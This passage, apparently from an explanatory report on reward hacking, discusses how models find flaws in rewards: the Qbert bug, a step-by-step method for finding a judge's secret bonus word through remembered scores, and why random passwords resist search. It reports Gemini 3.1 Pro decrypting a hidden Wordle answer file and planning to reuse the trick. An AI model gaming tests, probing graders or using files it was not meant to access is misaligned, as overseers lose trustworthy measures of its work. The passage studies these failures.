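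But a model can't always rely on what it has read. The Qbert bug was unknown even to the game's original developers, so no model could have read about it before someone found it. A model with the game's code might have worked it out, but a model that saw only the screen would have had to find it by playing. Georgiev and colleagues saw a similar limit in mathematics. AlphaEvolve was good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but they doubt it is the right tool for problems that need a new insight.

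A model that doesn't know where the flaw is can use feedback to find it, if it remembers the feedback. Suppose a judge secretly gives a bonus for one of 50,000 words. A model that suspects this and can see its scores could put 100 of the words in each answer. On average, it would need about 250 answers to find a batch that earns the bonus, and about seven more to identify the word by repeatedly halving the batch. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model cannot search this way, because each rollout starts with no memory of earlier scores. An agent with lasting memory, like the Wordle players, could do so.

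Feedback of this kind does not help a model guess a random password when the reward gives no credit for a partial match. There are about 4 × 10³⁹ possible passwords of 20 printable characters, and a clever model would need as many guesses as a blind search. Rarity fully protects such a reward unless the model can find the password elsewhere. In the hardest version of the Wordle test, the answer was encrypted, but the key was in another folder. In its notes from one sequence of games, Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded that it had used a decrypted file in the previous game and was checking whether the same method would work again.
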